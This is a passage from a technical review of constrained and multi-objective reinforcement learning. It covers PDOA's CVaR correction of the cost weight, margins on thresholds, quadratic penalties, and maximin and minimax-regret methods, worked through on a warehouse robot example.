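This is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the weight, which is the average of the highest fraction α of its distribution. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ is the cut-off with a fraction α of that distribution above it. The function φ is the standard normal density. Its value at the cut-off equals the integral of $x\,\varphi(x)$ above the cut-off, and dividing by α turns that integral into an average. Multiplying by σ and adding μ converts the result to the scale of the weight.

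With α = 1, $b$ is the mean of the whole distribution, so the estimate is not conservative. A smaller α drops more of the low values and raises $b$. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.7 in their constrained experiments, which drops the lowest 30 per cent of values.

| α | Standard deviations added to the mean | Chance that the true weight is still higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 42% |
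| 0.7 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 2% |

The last column assumes that the fitted Gaussian is accurate. Even then, α = 0.7 is a mild correction that leaves almost a one in three chance that the estimate is still too low. Finally, PDOA divides all the weights by their sum and gives the result to its preference-conditioned policy. The policy doesn't change, so an engineer can try a different α without retraining or fitting the Gaussian again.

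### The robot's corrected weight

Suppose the fitted mean of the warehouse robot's cost weight is 0.31, leaving 0.69 for deliveries. The robot chooses A below a cost weight of 1/3, B between 1/3 and 1/2, and C above 1/2. At the mean, it therefore chooses A, whose expected cost of 8 exceeds the threshold of 4.

If σ is 0.08 and α is 0.7, the correction raises the cost weight to 0.350. The two weights add up to 1.040, and dividing by this sum gives a cost weight of 0.336. That is just enough to select B, which removes the violation and lowers the reward from 10 to 8.

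Now suppose the demonstrations are less informative, so that σ is 0.2, and the engineer chooses an α of 0.05. The corrected weight is 0.72, which becomes 0.51 after renormalising. The robot switches to C and earns 3 units less than it would with B. The table gives the final cost weight and the selected policy for other values of α.

| α | σ = 0.08 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.310 (A) | 0.310 (A) |
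| 0.9 | 0.321 (A) | 0.336 (B) |
| 0.7 | 0.336 (B) | 0.372 (B) |
| 0.5 | 0.351 (B) | 0.405 (B) |
| 0.3 | 0.369 (B) | 0.440 (B) |
| 0.1 | 0.395 (B) | 0.489 (B) |
| 0.05 | 0.408 (B) | 0.512 (C) |

Most values of α work here because B is the best choice over a wide range of weights. On a task where the right range is narrow, the engineer would have to choose α more carefully, but would have little basis for the choice without knowing the threshold.

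Renormalising weakens the correction. If the correction adds Δ to a mean of μ, the final weight rises only by

$$\frac{\Delta\,(1-\mu)}{1+\Delta}.$$

In the first example, renormalising shrinks an increase of 0.040 to 0.026. This can change which option is selected. With σ at 0.07, the weight before renormalising is 0.345, which would select B, but the final weight is 0.3332, which is just below 1/3 and selects A. The increase shrinks most for users who are already cautious. At a mean of 0.8, an increase of 0.040 falls to less than 0.008. An engineer could avoid the problem by fixing the cost weight at $b$ and scaling down only the reward weights so that the total is still 1.

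The correction also shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, because σ falls and $b$ moves towards μ. In a well-behaved estimation problem, quadrupling the independent data halves σ. A smaller correction is sensible if the mean also approaches the true weight, since there is then less error to guard against. But if a systematic error keeps the mean at 0.31, halving σ from 0.08 to 0.04 lowers the final weight to 0.324. The extra demonstrations then cause a violation, because the robot goes back to A.

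### Tests with hidden thresholds

Lin and colleagues tested PDOA on eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, using recordings from the collection Liu and colleagues published. A ball, a car, a drone or a four-legged "ant" has to run to a target or move in circles. It earns reward for speed and incurs cost in risky areas. For scale, *GAS* (2026), a later paper that uses the same recordings, lists a highest total cost of 40 per 200-step episode for the running car and 200 per 500-step episode for the circling ant.

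For each task, the team chose six evenly spaced thresholds. Instead of giving PDOA each threshold, they gave it 128 transitions from the highest-reward recordings that met the threshold. They again used three random seeds.

They also built four tasks with two ordinary objectives and one cost by adding a speed limit to simulated robots from the unconstrained tests (the ant, the hopper, the half-cheetah and the swimmer). Every step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, and the thresholds ranged from 10 to 250 (200 for the swimmer). They paired each of six thresholds with several weightings of the two objectives, so PDOA had to infer both a trade-off and a level of caution from the same 128 transitions.

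Two of the rival methods, fine-tuned imitation and Prompt-MODT, were also given only the demonstrations. The reference for the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks was the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which takes the true threshold as an input. For the speed-limit tasks, the reference was the best results from running the trained MODF policy with a fine grid of weights.

PDOA with MODF came close to both references. At very tight thresholds, it either met the limit or had few violations, and on the BulletSafetyGym tasks its reward was comparable to CDT's or higher. The two rivals without the threshold exceeded the limit in most environments, and on the speed-limit tasks their behaviour barely changed with the threshold. But PDOA did badly on the BulletSafetyGym tasks when it used MORvS, which must predict the return each weighting can achieve. Lin and colleagues blame the many poor trajectories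 in the recordings, which make this prediction difficult.

Lin and colleagues published the constrained results only as plots, so there are no exact figures for the violations avoided or the reward given up. CDT's results in another paper give some idea of what coming close to CDT means. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists normalised reward and cost on the same eight tasks for CDT and for an agent that imitates only the safe recordings. A cost above 1 is a violation.

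| Task | CDT reward | CDT cost | Safe imitation reward | Safe imitation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, running | 0.39 | 1.16 | 0.27 | 1.46 |
| Car, running | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Drone, running | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Ant, running | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 1.09 |
| Ball, circling | 0.77 | 1.07 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Car, circling | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Drone, circling | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
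| Ant, circling | 0.54 | 1.78 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

CDT exceeded the limit on three of the eight tasks, by 78 per cent on one, even though it was given the limit. These figures are averages over three thresholds instead of PDOA's six, so they can't be compared point by point with Lin and colleagues' plots. But a method that matches CDT can still exceed the limit fairly often. PDOA's achievement is getting about as close to the limit as CDT without being given it.

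### Changing α and the number of demonstrations

In a separate test, Lin and colleagues varied the strength of the correction on some of the safety tasks. A smaller α, which makes the correction more cautious, reduced violations further and eventually removed them on those tasks. Some violations remained at the default α of 0.7, as expected from a correction of half a standard deviation.

The correction may also explain why PDOA stayed fairly safe in the test with only 16 transitions, and why more transitions mainly increased its reward. A small sample gives a wide Gaussian and a high cost weight, which makes the agent cautious, and a larger sample makes it less cautious. But more data also improves the mean, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

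Neither test compares the correction with adding the same amount to every cost weight, which would also reduce violations. The experiments are therefore good evidence for raising the cost weight, but weaker evidence for using σ to decide how much to raise it.

### Errors that the correction doesn't cover

The allowance is only as reliable as σ, which can be too small for the reasons given in the previous section. Until someone checks how often the true weight falls within the predicted range, α can be used to adjust how cautious the estimate is, but it can't be interpreted as a probability of safety.

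With several costs, extra caution about one can cause a violation of another. Suppose a robot has weights of 0.4 on deliveries, 0.3 on avoiding collisions and 0.3 on saving energy, and a limit of 3 on each cost. Policies X and Y do equally well on deliveries. X has a collision cost of 2 and an energy cost of 2, while Y has a collision cost of 1 and an energy cost of 3.1. The weighted cost is 1.20 for X and 1.23 for Y, so the robot chooses X and meets both limits. Now suppose the collision weight is uncertain, with a σ of 0.2, while the energy weight is known exactly. With α = 0.7, the correction raises the collision weight to 0.40. The weighted cost becomes 1.40 for X and 1.33 for Y, so the robot switches to Y and breaks the energy limit. All of Lin and colleagues' tasks had only one cost, so this problem couldn't arise in their experiments.

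A correction to the weight also cannot help when policies tie or the Pareto front is nonconvex, because even the exact weight can then select a policy that exceeds the cost limit.

PDOA can still allow very costly episodes, because it applies CVaR to its uncertainty about the weight and constrains only the average cost. Policy B's expected cost of 4 per shift could come from nine shifts without a collision and one with 40. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measure this risk as the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes. On a task where a robot pushes a box among hazards, one method had an average cost of 20, within the budget of 25, but an average of 204 over its worst tenth of episodes.

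They also tested Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which applies the same Gaussian formula to the predicted cost instead of the weight. With α at 0.1, its worst episodes stayed within the budget in every run on two of four robot-movement tasks. On the ant task, one of these two, its average return was −683, while another cautious method was also safe and had a return of 2,656. On the hopper task, the worst tenth of WCSAC's episodes had an average cost of about 180, seven times the budget. The formula is exact for a Gaussian, but a critic can predict the distribution badly, and real costs may not be Gaussian.

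### Later work on hidden limits

Later papers don't appear to have reused PDOA's correction, although several study related problems. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with a threshold that is unknown during training and can change after deployment. The user supplies the threshold at deployment, so the method doesn't need to infer a weight. It was safe on a larger share of tasks than competing methods, and it works as a wrapper around existing offline algorithms.

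*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) is closer to PDOA because its method also learns caution from demonstrations. On a navigation task, the method had a cost of 34.2, compared with 49.2 for an agent trained without constraints and 44.8 for a competing method that imitates the demonstrations. On another task, it cut the cost by 76 per cent, but the reward became slightly negative.

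In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) provide the kind of guarantee that PDOA lacks. They learn separate reward functions from different groups' comparisons of behaviour, then maximise the benefit to one population while keeping a protected group's welfare above a minimum. They analyse how statistical error in the learned rewards affects the multiplier and prove a high-probability bound on the constraint violation. In their setting, however, the minimum is known.

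### Tightening the threshold

An engineer who knows the threshold can be cautious by training the agent with a stricter one, as Spoor and colleagues suggest.

The loss of reward is easy to bound when the agent may randomise between policies. Suppose the threshold is $d$ and a known safe policy has expected cost $d-\xi$. To keep the expected cost at least $h$ below the threshold, the agent can run the safe policy in a fraction $h/\xi$ of episodes and the best permitted policy in the rest. The reward falls by at most $h/\xi$ times the difference between the two policies' rewards. In the robot example, C's cost is 3 below the threshold of 4 and its reward is 3 below B's, so a margin of 1 lowers the reward by at most 1. The mixture of B and C at a limit of 3 earns 7 instead of 8.

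*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) proves a bound of this form. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves that a small enough margin can remove the constraint violation that a standard multiplier method leaves. The method needs a number of iterations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ to come within ε of the best reward, with or without the margin.

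Adding a margin to the threshold thus has a predictable effect, measured in the same units as the cost. The effect of correcting the weight is neither predictable nor in those units, because a small increase may change nothing or may switch the agent to a much more cautious policy.

A margin can also protect against bad episodes. Su and colleagues train a model on safe recordings only, and relabel each one as if it had used up the whole cost allowance. The model therefore learns from many recordings that stay well below the limit, instead of only from the few that end close to it. If the model's plan leaves a margin δ below the threshold, they bound the probability that an episode exceeds the threshold by

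$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\delta-eH)^2}{2HC_{\max}^2}\right),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of one step, and $e$ is the average error in predicting a step's cost. The bound falls quickly as the margin grows, but it starts out loose. With 200 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and an error of 0.01, a margin of 22 only guarantees a violation probability below 37 per cent, and it takes a margin of 42 to get below 2 per cent. The running car has episodes of this length, but its highest recorded cost is only 40.

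In practice the method did much better than the bound. On the running tasks with the ball, car and drone, its normalised costs were 0.23, 0.08 and 0.03, all far below the limit, compared with 1.16, 0.65 and 0.79 for CDT. Its rewards were 3 to 21 per cent lower than CDT's, at 0.31, 0.96 and 0.56 compared with 0.39, 0.99 and 0.63.

### When a stricter limit doesn't help

A margin only works if the algorithm can reach the stricter limit. Tetteh and Fleming trained two multiplier methods with targets of 25, 10 and 5, and checked whether the worst tenth of episodes stayed within a budget of 25. On the half-cheetah, one method had an average cost of 308 with a target of 25. With a target of 10, the worst tenth of its episodes had zero cost, and its return was 1,693, about half the 3,255 of the unsafe version. On the hopper, a target of 5 removed its violations and lowered its return from 1,164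 to 1,000. The other method succeeded on the hopper with a target of 5, but none of the three targets made it safe on the half-cheetah. Each result with a stricter target comes from a single training run.

On a navigation task with many hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint, and all failed. As the penalties grew, the return dropped towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130. They found that extra caution worked only on tasks where policies often produced episodes that were both safe and rewarding.

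*OmniPiano* (2026) found a similar obstacle with simulated robot hands that play the piano under a limit on motor power. It trained two standard algorithms, CPO and CUP, with limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. CPO played less accurately under stricter limits, but CUP was least accurate under the loosest limit. Both still exceeded the strictest limit after five million steps. However, in *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of tasks in which the agent sees through a camera, a multiplier method stayed close to every limit tested and earned less reward as the limits tightened.

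### Margins that shrink with experience

PDOA's allowance shrinks as evidence accumulates, and some methods shrink a margin on the threshold in the same way. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study agents that don't know their thresholds but observe a noisy sample of them after every action. Their algorithm averages recent samples and adds a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of samples for that state and action. (Their constraints are minimum requirements, so a higher threshold is stricter.)

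The margin comes from a probability bound, so with high probability the true threshold is no stricter than the one the agent uses. PDOA's σ has no such guarantee. But the margin stays large until the agent has many samples. For a task with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, with 10,000 training episodes and 95 per cent confidence, the margin for one state and action is still 8.7 after 100 samples, although the threshold can't exceed 10. After 10,000 samples it is 0.87.

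Zuo and He prove that, over $T$ episodes, the total loss of reward and the total violation both grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average per episode goes to zero. In their analysis, the cautious version has fewer violations but loses more reward than one that subtracts the margin. They also propose blending the two thresholds, with a setting that plays much the same role as α. The work is purely theoretical, and it assumes feedback that PDOA's user doesn't provide, because a handful of safe demonstrations contains no direct measurement of the limit.

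*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) applies a shrinking margin when the threshold is known but the environment isn't. After $k$ episodes, the margin is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\log k/k}$. The agent can violate the constraint early on, when it has little data, but its total violation stays bounded however long it learns.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses a band around the limit instead of a single stricter value. If a cautious estimate of the policy's cost is below the band, training improves the reward. If the estimate is above the band, training only reduces the cost. Within the band, the algorithm combines the reward and cost gradients so that they conflict less. This avoids abrupt switches at the limit, but the engineer has to choose the width of the band on each side.

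### Quadratic penalties

A quadratic penalty subtracts a multiple ρ of the squared excess cost from the reward:

$$J(\pi)-\rho\,\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi)-d\big)^2.$$

Unlike a cost weight, the penalty is zero for any policy within the limit, so it doesn't reward the agent for being safer than necessary. But it is very weak just above the limit. Suppose the warehouse robot chooses randomly between A and B, running A on a fraction $p$ of shifts. Its reward is $8+2p$ and its excess cost is $4p$, so its score is $8+2p-16\rho p^2$. This is highest at $p=1/(16\rho)$ (for ρ of at least 1/16), where the excess cost is $1/(4\rho)$. The robot exceeds the limit by 0.25 when ρ is 1 and by 0.025 when ρ is 10, but no finite ρ eliminates the violation.

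*CSPO* (2026) states that smooth penalties such as the quadratic usually match the constrained problem exactly only as ρ goes to infinity. Certain penalties with a kink at the constraint limit can be exact at a finite strength. In the robot's case, a penalty proportional to the excess removes the violation once its coefficient is above 0.5, the multiplier at which A and B tie.

Large coefficients amplify the variance of the gradients in noisy training and can make the policy too cautious. Excess caution is most likely when the algorithm penalises each episode separately, because a policy whose average cost is within the limit is still penalised for every episode above it. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) write in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* that setting the coefficient ρ too high gives a safe but needlessly poor policy, while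 setting it too low makes the agent ignore the constraints.

Their solution combines a moderate penalty with margins on the thresholds. In the robot example, the penalty leaves an excess of 0.25 when ρ is 1, so an engineer who sets the limit to 3.75 gets a cost of exactly 4.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues applied the method to a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria make phycocyanin, a blue pigment. The agent controls the light and the supply of nitrate. It must keep the nitrate concentration below a limit and the amount of pigment below a fixed fraction of the biomass. Both conditions must hold throughout at least 99 per cent of batches.

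The algorithm first trains a policy without margins and simulates 500 batches to measure how much each constrained quantity varies. It uses this spread to calculate an initial margin for each constraint at each time step. It then multiplies all the margins by a common factor, retrains the policy, tests it on new batches, and adjusts the factor by bisection. It aims for 99 per cent confidence that the true success rate is at least 99 per cent. With 500 test batches, a policy that fails even once misses that standard.

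Without margins, the policy broke the nitrate limit in the middle of the batch and the pigment limit towards the end, and finished with a pigment concentration of 0.172. With margins, it met the required success rate and finished at 0.159, about 8 per cent lower. Setting the margins this way requires a simulator that represents the real uncertainty and a known limit to measure failures against. PDOA has neither, so it can't adjust α by counting violations before deployment.

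## Optimising for the worst case over a set of weights

Robust optimisation considers the whole range of an uncertain weight, whereas a conservative estimate replaces it with one cautious value. The engineer specifies an uncertainty set containing every weighting that might be right, and the agent looks for a policy that performs acceptably under all of them. The engineer does not need to assign probabilities to the weightings or choose a best guess. However, the methods in this section measure performance by the weighted sum of reward and cost, so a robust policy can still exceed a cost threshold.

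### Maximin and minimax regret

Let $W$ be the uncertainty set and $J_w(\pi)$ the weighted value of policy π. Maximin chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w\in W}\ J_w(\pi).$$

The regret of a policy under weights $w$ is how far its value falls short of the best achievable value under the same weights. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

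$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{w\in W}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}J_w(\pi')-J_w(\pi)\Big].$$

If a policy's largest regret over $W$ is δ, no other policy is more than δ better, whichever weights in $W$ are the true ones.

Suppose the warehouse owner knows only that the right multiplier is between 0.3 and 1.5. Each policy's score is linear in the multiplier, so its worst score is at one end of the range. Its largest regret is also at one end, because the best achievable score is a convex function of the multiplier.

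| Policy | Score at 0.3 | Score at 1.5 | Worst score | Regret at 0.3 | Regret at 1.5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.6 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 6.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |

Maximin picks C, with a worst score of 3.5. Minimax regret picks B, with a largest regret of 1.5.

Every score falls as the multiplier rises, so the worst case is always a multiplier of 1.5. Maximin therefore doesn't depend on the lower end of the range, and it gives the same result as a conservative estimate set to the top. Minimax regret depends on both ends. It rules out C because, if the owner hardly minds bumps, C's caution leaves it 2.9 units below the best option.

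Maximin also depends on where the engineer puts the zero of each scale. Suppose the engineer counts bumps avoided, relative to A's 8, instead of bumps. This adds $8m$ to every policy's score, so the trade-offs don't change. But the scores are now 10 for A, $8+4m$ for B and $5+7m$ for C, with worst values of 10, 9.2 and 7.1. Maximin therefore switches from C, the safest policy, to A, the most dangerous. The regrets don't change, because they are differences between scores at the same multiplier. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems...*, point out the same dependence in a hospital planning problem and keep their reference points fixed for this reason.

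Randomising can lower the largest regret further. If the robot runs B on 81 per cent of shifts and C on the rest, its regret is 1.21 at both ends of the range. Grand-Clément gives a minimal example of why randomising also helps maximin, with one state and two actions. Only one action gives a reward, and the agent doesn't know which. Committing to either action risks getting nothing, while choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees half of the maximum reward in expectation.

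### What maximin guarantees

Uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain dynamics, because a policy's expected return is linear in the rewards. Grand-Clément shows that a linear program computes the maximin policy if the possible rewards form a finite list or a polytope. The policy needs no memory but may have to randomise. Comparable results for uncertain transition probabilities also require the uncertainty in each state to be unrelated to the uncertainty in the others. If rewards and transitions are both uncertain, even finding the worst-case value of a single given policy can be NP-hard.

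Grand-Clément proves that observing rewards never improves an agent's worst case when the set of possible rewards is convex and compact. Learning the true weights from observed rewards can help when the set is not convex. In the two-action example with a discount factor of 0.9, only two reward functions are possible, so the agent can tell from its first reward which action is rewarded, and its expected return is 9.5 instead of 5. If every blend of the two reward functions is also possible, the worst case is the even blend, under which both actions give the same reward and there is nothing to learn.

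A related method, worst-case scalarisation, scores each policy by its lowest objective, $\min_i J_i(\pi)$. This is the same as maximin over all non-negative weights that sum to one, because the least favourable weights put all the weight on the worst objective. Its Pareto guarantees are weaker than those of a fixed weighted sum with positive weights, for which every solution is Pareto optimal. If all objectives share the same dynamics, every Pareto-optimal policy is also a solution of such a sum for some positive weights.

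With worst-case scalarisation, no policy can beat a solution on every objective, and at least one solution is Pareto optimal, but other solutions may be dominated. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, policies with returns of (1, 1) and (1, 2) are both solutions, although the second dominates the first. A Pareto-optimal policy with returns of (0.5, 4) is not a solution. An engineer can avoid dominated solutions by choosing the solution whose returns have the highest sum.

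The guarantee is weak because the worst-case weighting can give an objective no weight. If $W$ is closed and every weighting in it gives every objective positive weight, a policy that dominates another scores higher under every weighting in $W$. Its worst score is therefore also higher, so maximin never selects the dominated policy.

Robust criteria can also select policies in the concave parts of a Pareto front, which no fixed weight selects. Suppose the robot can't randomise but has an extra policy with a reward of 7.3 and a cost of 3.4. At every multiplier, either B or C scores higher. But for multipliers from 0.3 to 1.5, the extra policy's largest regret is 1.32, lower than B's 1.5. Boresta and colleagues found a real example among eleven possible ways of running an emergency department, one that was not the best for any fixed weight but that the robust criterion could select.

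### Computing minimax regret

Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier, of the University of Toronto, developed methods for minimax regret in three papers between 2009 and 2011. The papers study imprecise-reward Markov decision processes, in which the agent knows the dynamics but knows only that the reward function lies in some polytope. Uncertain weights on known objectives are a special case with few unknowns.

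Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), treat the problem as a game against an imaginary adversary, who chooses the reward function that makes the agent's regret largest. (Some methods for training language models use a similar game, in which the adversary chooses a distribution over preferences.) Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find the policy with the smallest largest regret against a short list of pairs, each consisting of a reward function and the best policy for it. This is a linear program.
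2. Find the reward function in the whole set that gives this policy the most regret, and the best policy for that reward function.
3. If this regret is no larger than in step 1, stop. Otherwise, add the new pair to the list and repeat.

For the warehouse robot, suppose the list starts with the multiplier 1.5 and its best policy, C. The agent chooses C, which has no regret at 1.5. The adversary then chooses 0.3, where A is 2.9 better than C. Once 0.3 and A are also on the list, the agent chooses the mixture of B and C whose regret is 1.21. No multiplier in the range gives this mixture a larger regret, so the algorithm stops after two multipliers.

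The slow part is finding the adversary's response, which requires an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. The running time rises steeply with the number of states. Dynamic programming, which solves ordinary decision processes one step at a time, can't replace the integer program because it would make the adversary too powerful by letting it choose new rewards at every step. Regan and Boutilier also tried letting the variables take fractional values. This was much faster, and the average error in minimax regret was well under 10 per cent, but this version can only underestimate the regret, so it doesn't give a guaranteed upper limit.

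*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) makes the adversary's problem easier to solve. The adversary's best answer always includes a policy that is optimal for some possible reward function. If the algorithm has a list of all such policies, it can solve one small linear program for each and take the largest result. On small random problems, this took about a tenth as long as the integer program. The problem is still NP-hard in general, because the list can be enormous.

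The length of the list depends mainly on the number of unknown reward parameters. These averages are for 20 random problems of each kind, all with 64 states.

| Unknown reward parameters | Policies optimal for some reward | Time to find them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states matters far less. With two parameters, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of policies from 3.5 to 11.3. This is encouraging for multi-objective problems, because three objectives have only two free weights, however large the environment is.

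A partial list of policies is often enough. If the best policy on the list is within ε of the true optimum for every possible reward, then the policy computed from the list has a maximum regret at most 2ε above the minimum. With six unknown parameters, 300 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 0.02 for problems with 128 states, and 500 policies did so for 256 states. Building the larger list took under two hours, but is needed only once. Each regret calculation then took less than half a second on average, fast enough to use while a person answers questions.

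### Questions that shrink the set

Minimax regret also shows which uncertainty is worth removing. With the range from 0.3 to 1.5, an engineer could ask the warehouse owner whether the right multiplier is at least 0.9. If the owner says yes, the robot switches to C and its largest regret falls from 1.5 to 0.3. If the owner says no, the robot keeps B and its largest regret falls to 0.8. The engineer could then ask whether the multiplier is at least 0.6. If it is, the range narrows to 0.6 to 0.9, where B is always best, so the regret is zero even though the owner never stated an exact multiplier.

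Regan and Boutilier use questions of this kind, asking whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least some value. They always ask about the midpoint of the remaining interval of possible values, so either answer halves it. To choose the state and action, they multiply the width of each interval by how often the current policy, or the adversary's, takes that action in that state. They therefore don't ask about an action that neither policy takes in a given state, even if the interval for its reward is wide.

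In tests on random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. At the end, the intervals still had 68 per cent of their original total width. A simpler strategy that always halved the widest interval cut the total width to 16 per cent but reduced regret more slowly.

A larger test problem, dividing computing resources between two servers as demand changed, had 900 combinations of state and action. When minimax regret guided the questions, regret was close to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the combinations. When maximin guided them, the questions covered 68 per cent and regret fell more slowly. On the random problems, the minimax-regret method even had better worst-case values than maximin, except in the earliest stages, because its questions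 removed more of the relevant uncertainty.

Each answer also shortens the list of policies that could be optimal. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), Regan and Boutilier therefore remove policies that are no longer optimal for any remaining reward function and use the computing time this saves to add more relevant ones. They add policies where the current list falls furthest short of the true optimum. This gives an upper bound on the regret at every stage, which the 2010 method lacked.

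They tested the approach on a model of a system that guides people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The system can wait, give prompts of increasing strength, or call a caregiver. The right balance between finishing the task and preserving the person's independence depends on 12 unknown reward parameters, which the system would learn by questioning a caregiver. The starting list held less than 5 per cent of the policies that could be optimal, which kept each regret calculation to a second or less. After each question, the algorithm had ten seconds to update the list.

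Updating the list of questions reduced the bound on regret to 20 per cent of its starting value after about 12 questions and led to the optimal policy after about 60. With a fixed list, the bound took almost 35 questions to fall to 20 per cent and stopped falling at about 18 per cent after 40.

In the 2009 tests, a program answered the questions using the true rewards and never made a mistake. A real caregiver might answer incorrectly, and a single wrong answer can rule out the true reward function. The bound on regret then no longer applies. Regan and Boutilier suggest also accepting "I'm not sure" as an answer, which would confine the reward to a narrow band around the value in the question.

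### Where the set comes from

Regan and Boutilier list several sources for the set, including bounds from an expert, answers to questions, and observed behaviour. Each source gives linear constraints on the rewards, which together define a polytope. For example, the warehouse owner's two comparisons in an earlier section limited the multiplier to between 0.5 and 1.

An engineer who has a sample of weightings can use percentiles to set the bounds of the uncertainty set. Boresta and colleagues prompted language-model agents to represent particular roles at an outpatient clinic, such as the scheduler, and to rate the importance of patient waiting time, doctor idle time, and overtime. The team rescaled each agent's ratings to sum to one, then used the 5th and 95th percentiles of each weight as the ends of an interval. The uncertainty set contains all weightings within these three intervals that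 sum to one. Because the team computed the intervals separately, the set can include combinations that no agent reported. Including them adds protection, but the worst case can then be a weighting that nobody holds.

The robust schedule differed from the best schedule for the average weights in ten of the 16 cases tested, which covered different clinic conditions and ways of combining the agents' views.

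For the emergency department, they inferred the weight on waiting time from the agents' choices between pairs of options. They then simulated new choices from the fitted model, refitted the weight 1,000 times, and took the middle 95 per cent of the results as an interval. With the larger of two language models, the interval for the agent representing operations staff ran from 0.58 to 0.80. With the smaller model, the intervals for two of the three roles ran from 0 to 1, covering every possible weight. Agents using the smaller model chose whichever option came first 85 to 90 per cent of the time, so their choices provided little evidence about any trade-off.

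Such an interval measures how precisely the data determine the weight if the fitted model is right, not whether a patient or doctor would choose that weight. Boresta and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they recommend checking preferences generated by language models before using them as weights.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, repeat the common objection to maximin that a policy that prepares for the worst case can perform poorly in most of the cases that occur. In the robot example, maximin picks C, although B scores higher over more than half of the range.

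Like Regan and Boutilier, they recommend minimax regret instead. Under maximin, a weighting that gives every policy a low score can determine the choice, even if the policies hardly differ under it. Minimax regret counts a weighting against a policy only if another policy would have done better under it. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, the minimax-regret policies were much closer to optimal under the true rewards than the maximin policies.

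But minimax regret is also sensitive to extremes. If the owner's range runs from 0.3 to 3, B's largest regret is 6 and C's is still 2.9, so C is also the minimax-regret choice. Neither criterion depends on how likely the extreme weight is, so an upper limit set carelessly high can lead to an overly cautious choice under both.

Worst-case optimisation can also be too cautious when the adversary has too much freedom. Suppose the robot runs A on one shift and C on the next. If the same multiplier applies to both shifts, the total regret is at most 5.5. If the adversary can use 1.5 for the first shift and 0.3 for the second, the total is 8.4. For an owner with fixed preferences, the correct figure is 5.5.

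Rigter and colleagues show what the extra freedom buys in computation. They write the regret of a policy in state $s$ as

$$\text{reg}(s,\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[Q^{\text{gap}}(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\text{reg}(s',\pi)\Big].$$

Here $Q^{\text{gap}}(s,a)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards, compared with acting optimally throughout. The regret of a whole run is the expected sum of these losses, which makes dynamic programming possible. Dynamic programming gives the exact minimum of the largest regret if the uncertainty at each state and action is independent of the rest. Preference weights are not independent, because the same weighting applies at every state and action. Treating them as independent overestimates the regret. As a compromise, Rigter and colleagues let the adversary change the parameters only every $n$ steps. A larger $n$ gives a closer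 approximation but takes longer to compute.

### Weights that change over time

An adversary that can change the weights is more realistic if the owner's preferences do change, but this approach still assumes the worst possible change at every step. In *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* (2022), Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa instead make the weights part of the state and give them their own dynamics. In the simplest version, the new state is the pair $(s,w)$, the weights move from $w$ to $w'$ with probability $P(w'|w)$, and the reward is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i r_i(s,a)$. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with a single reward, so standard algorithms can solve it.

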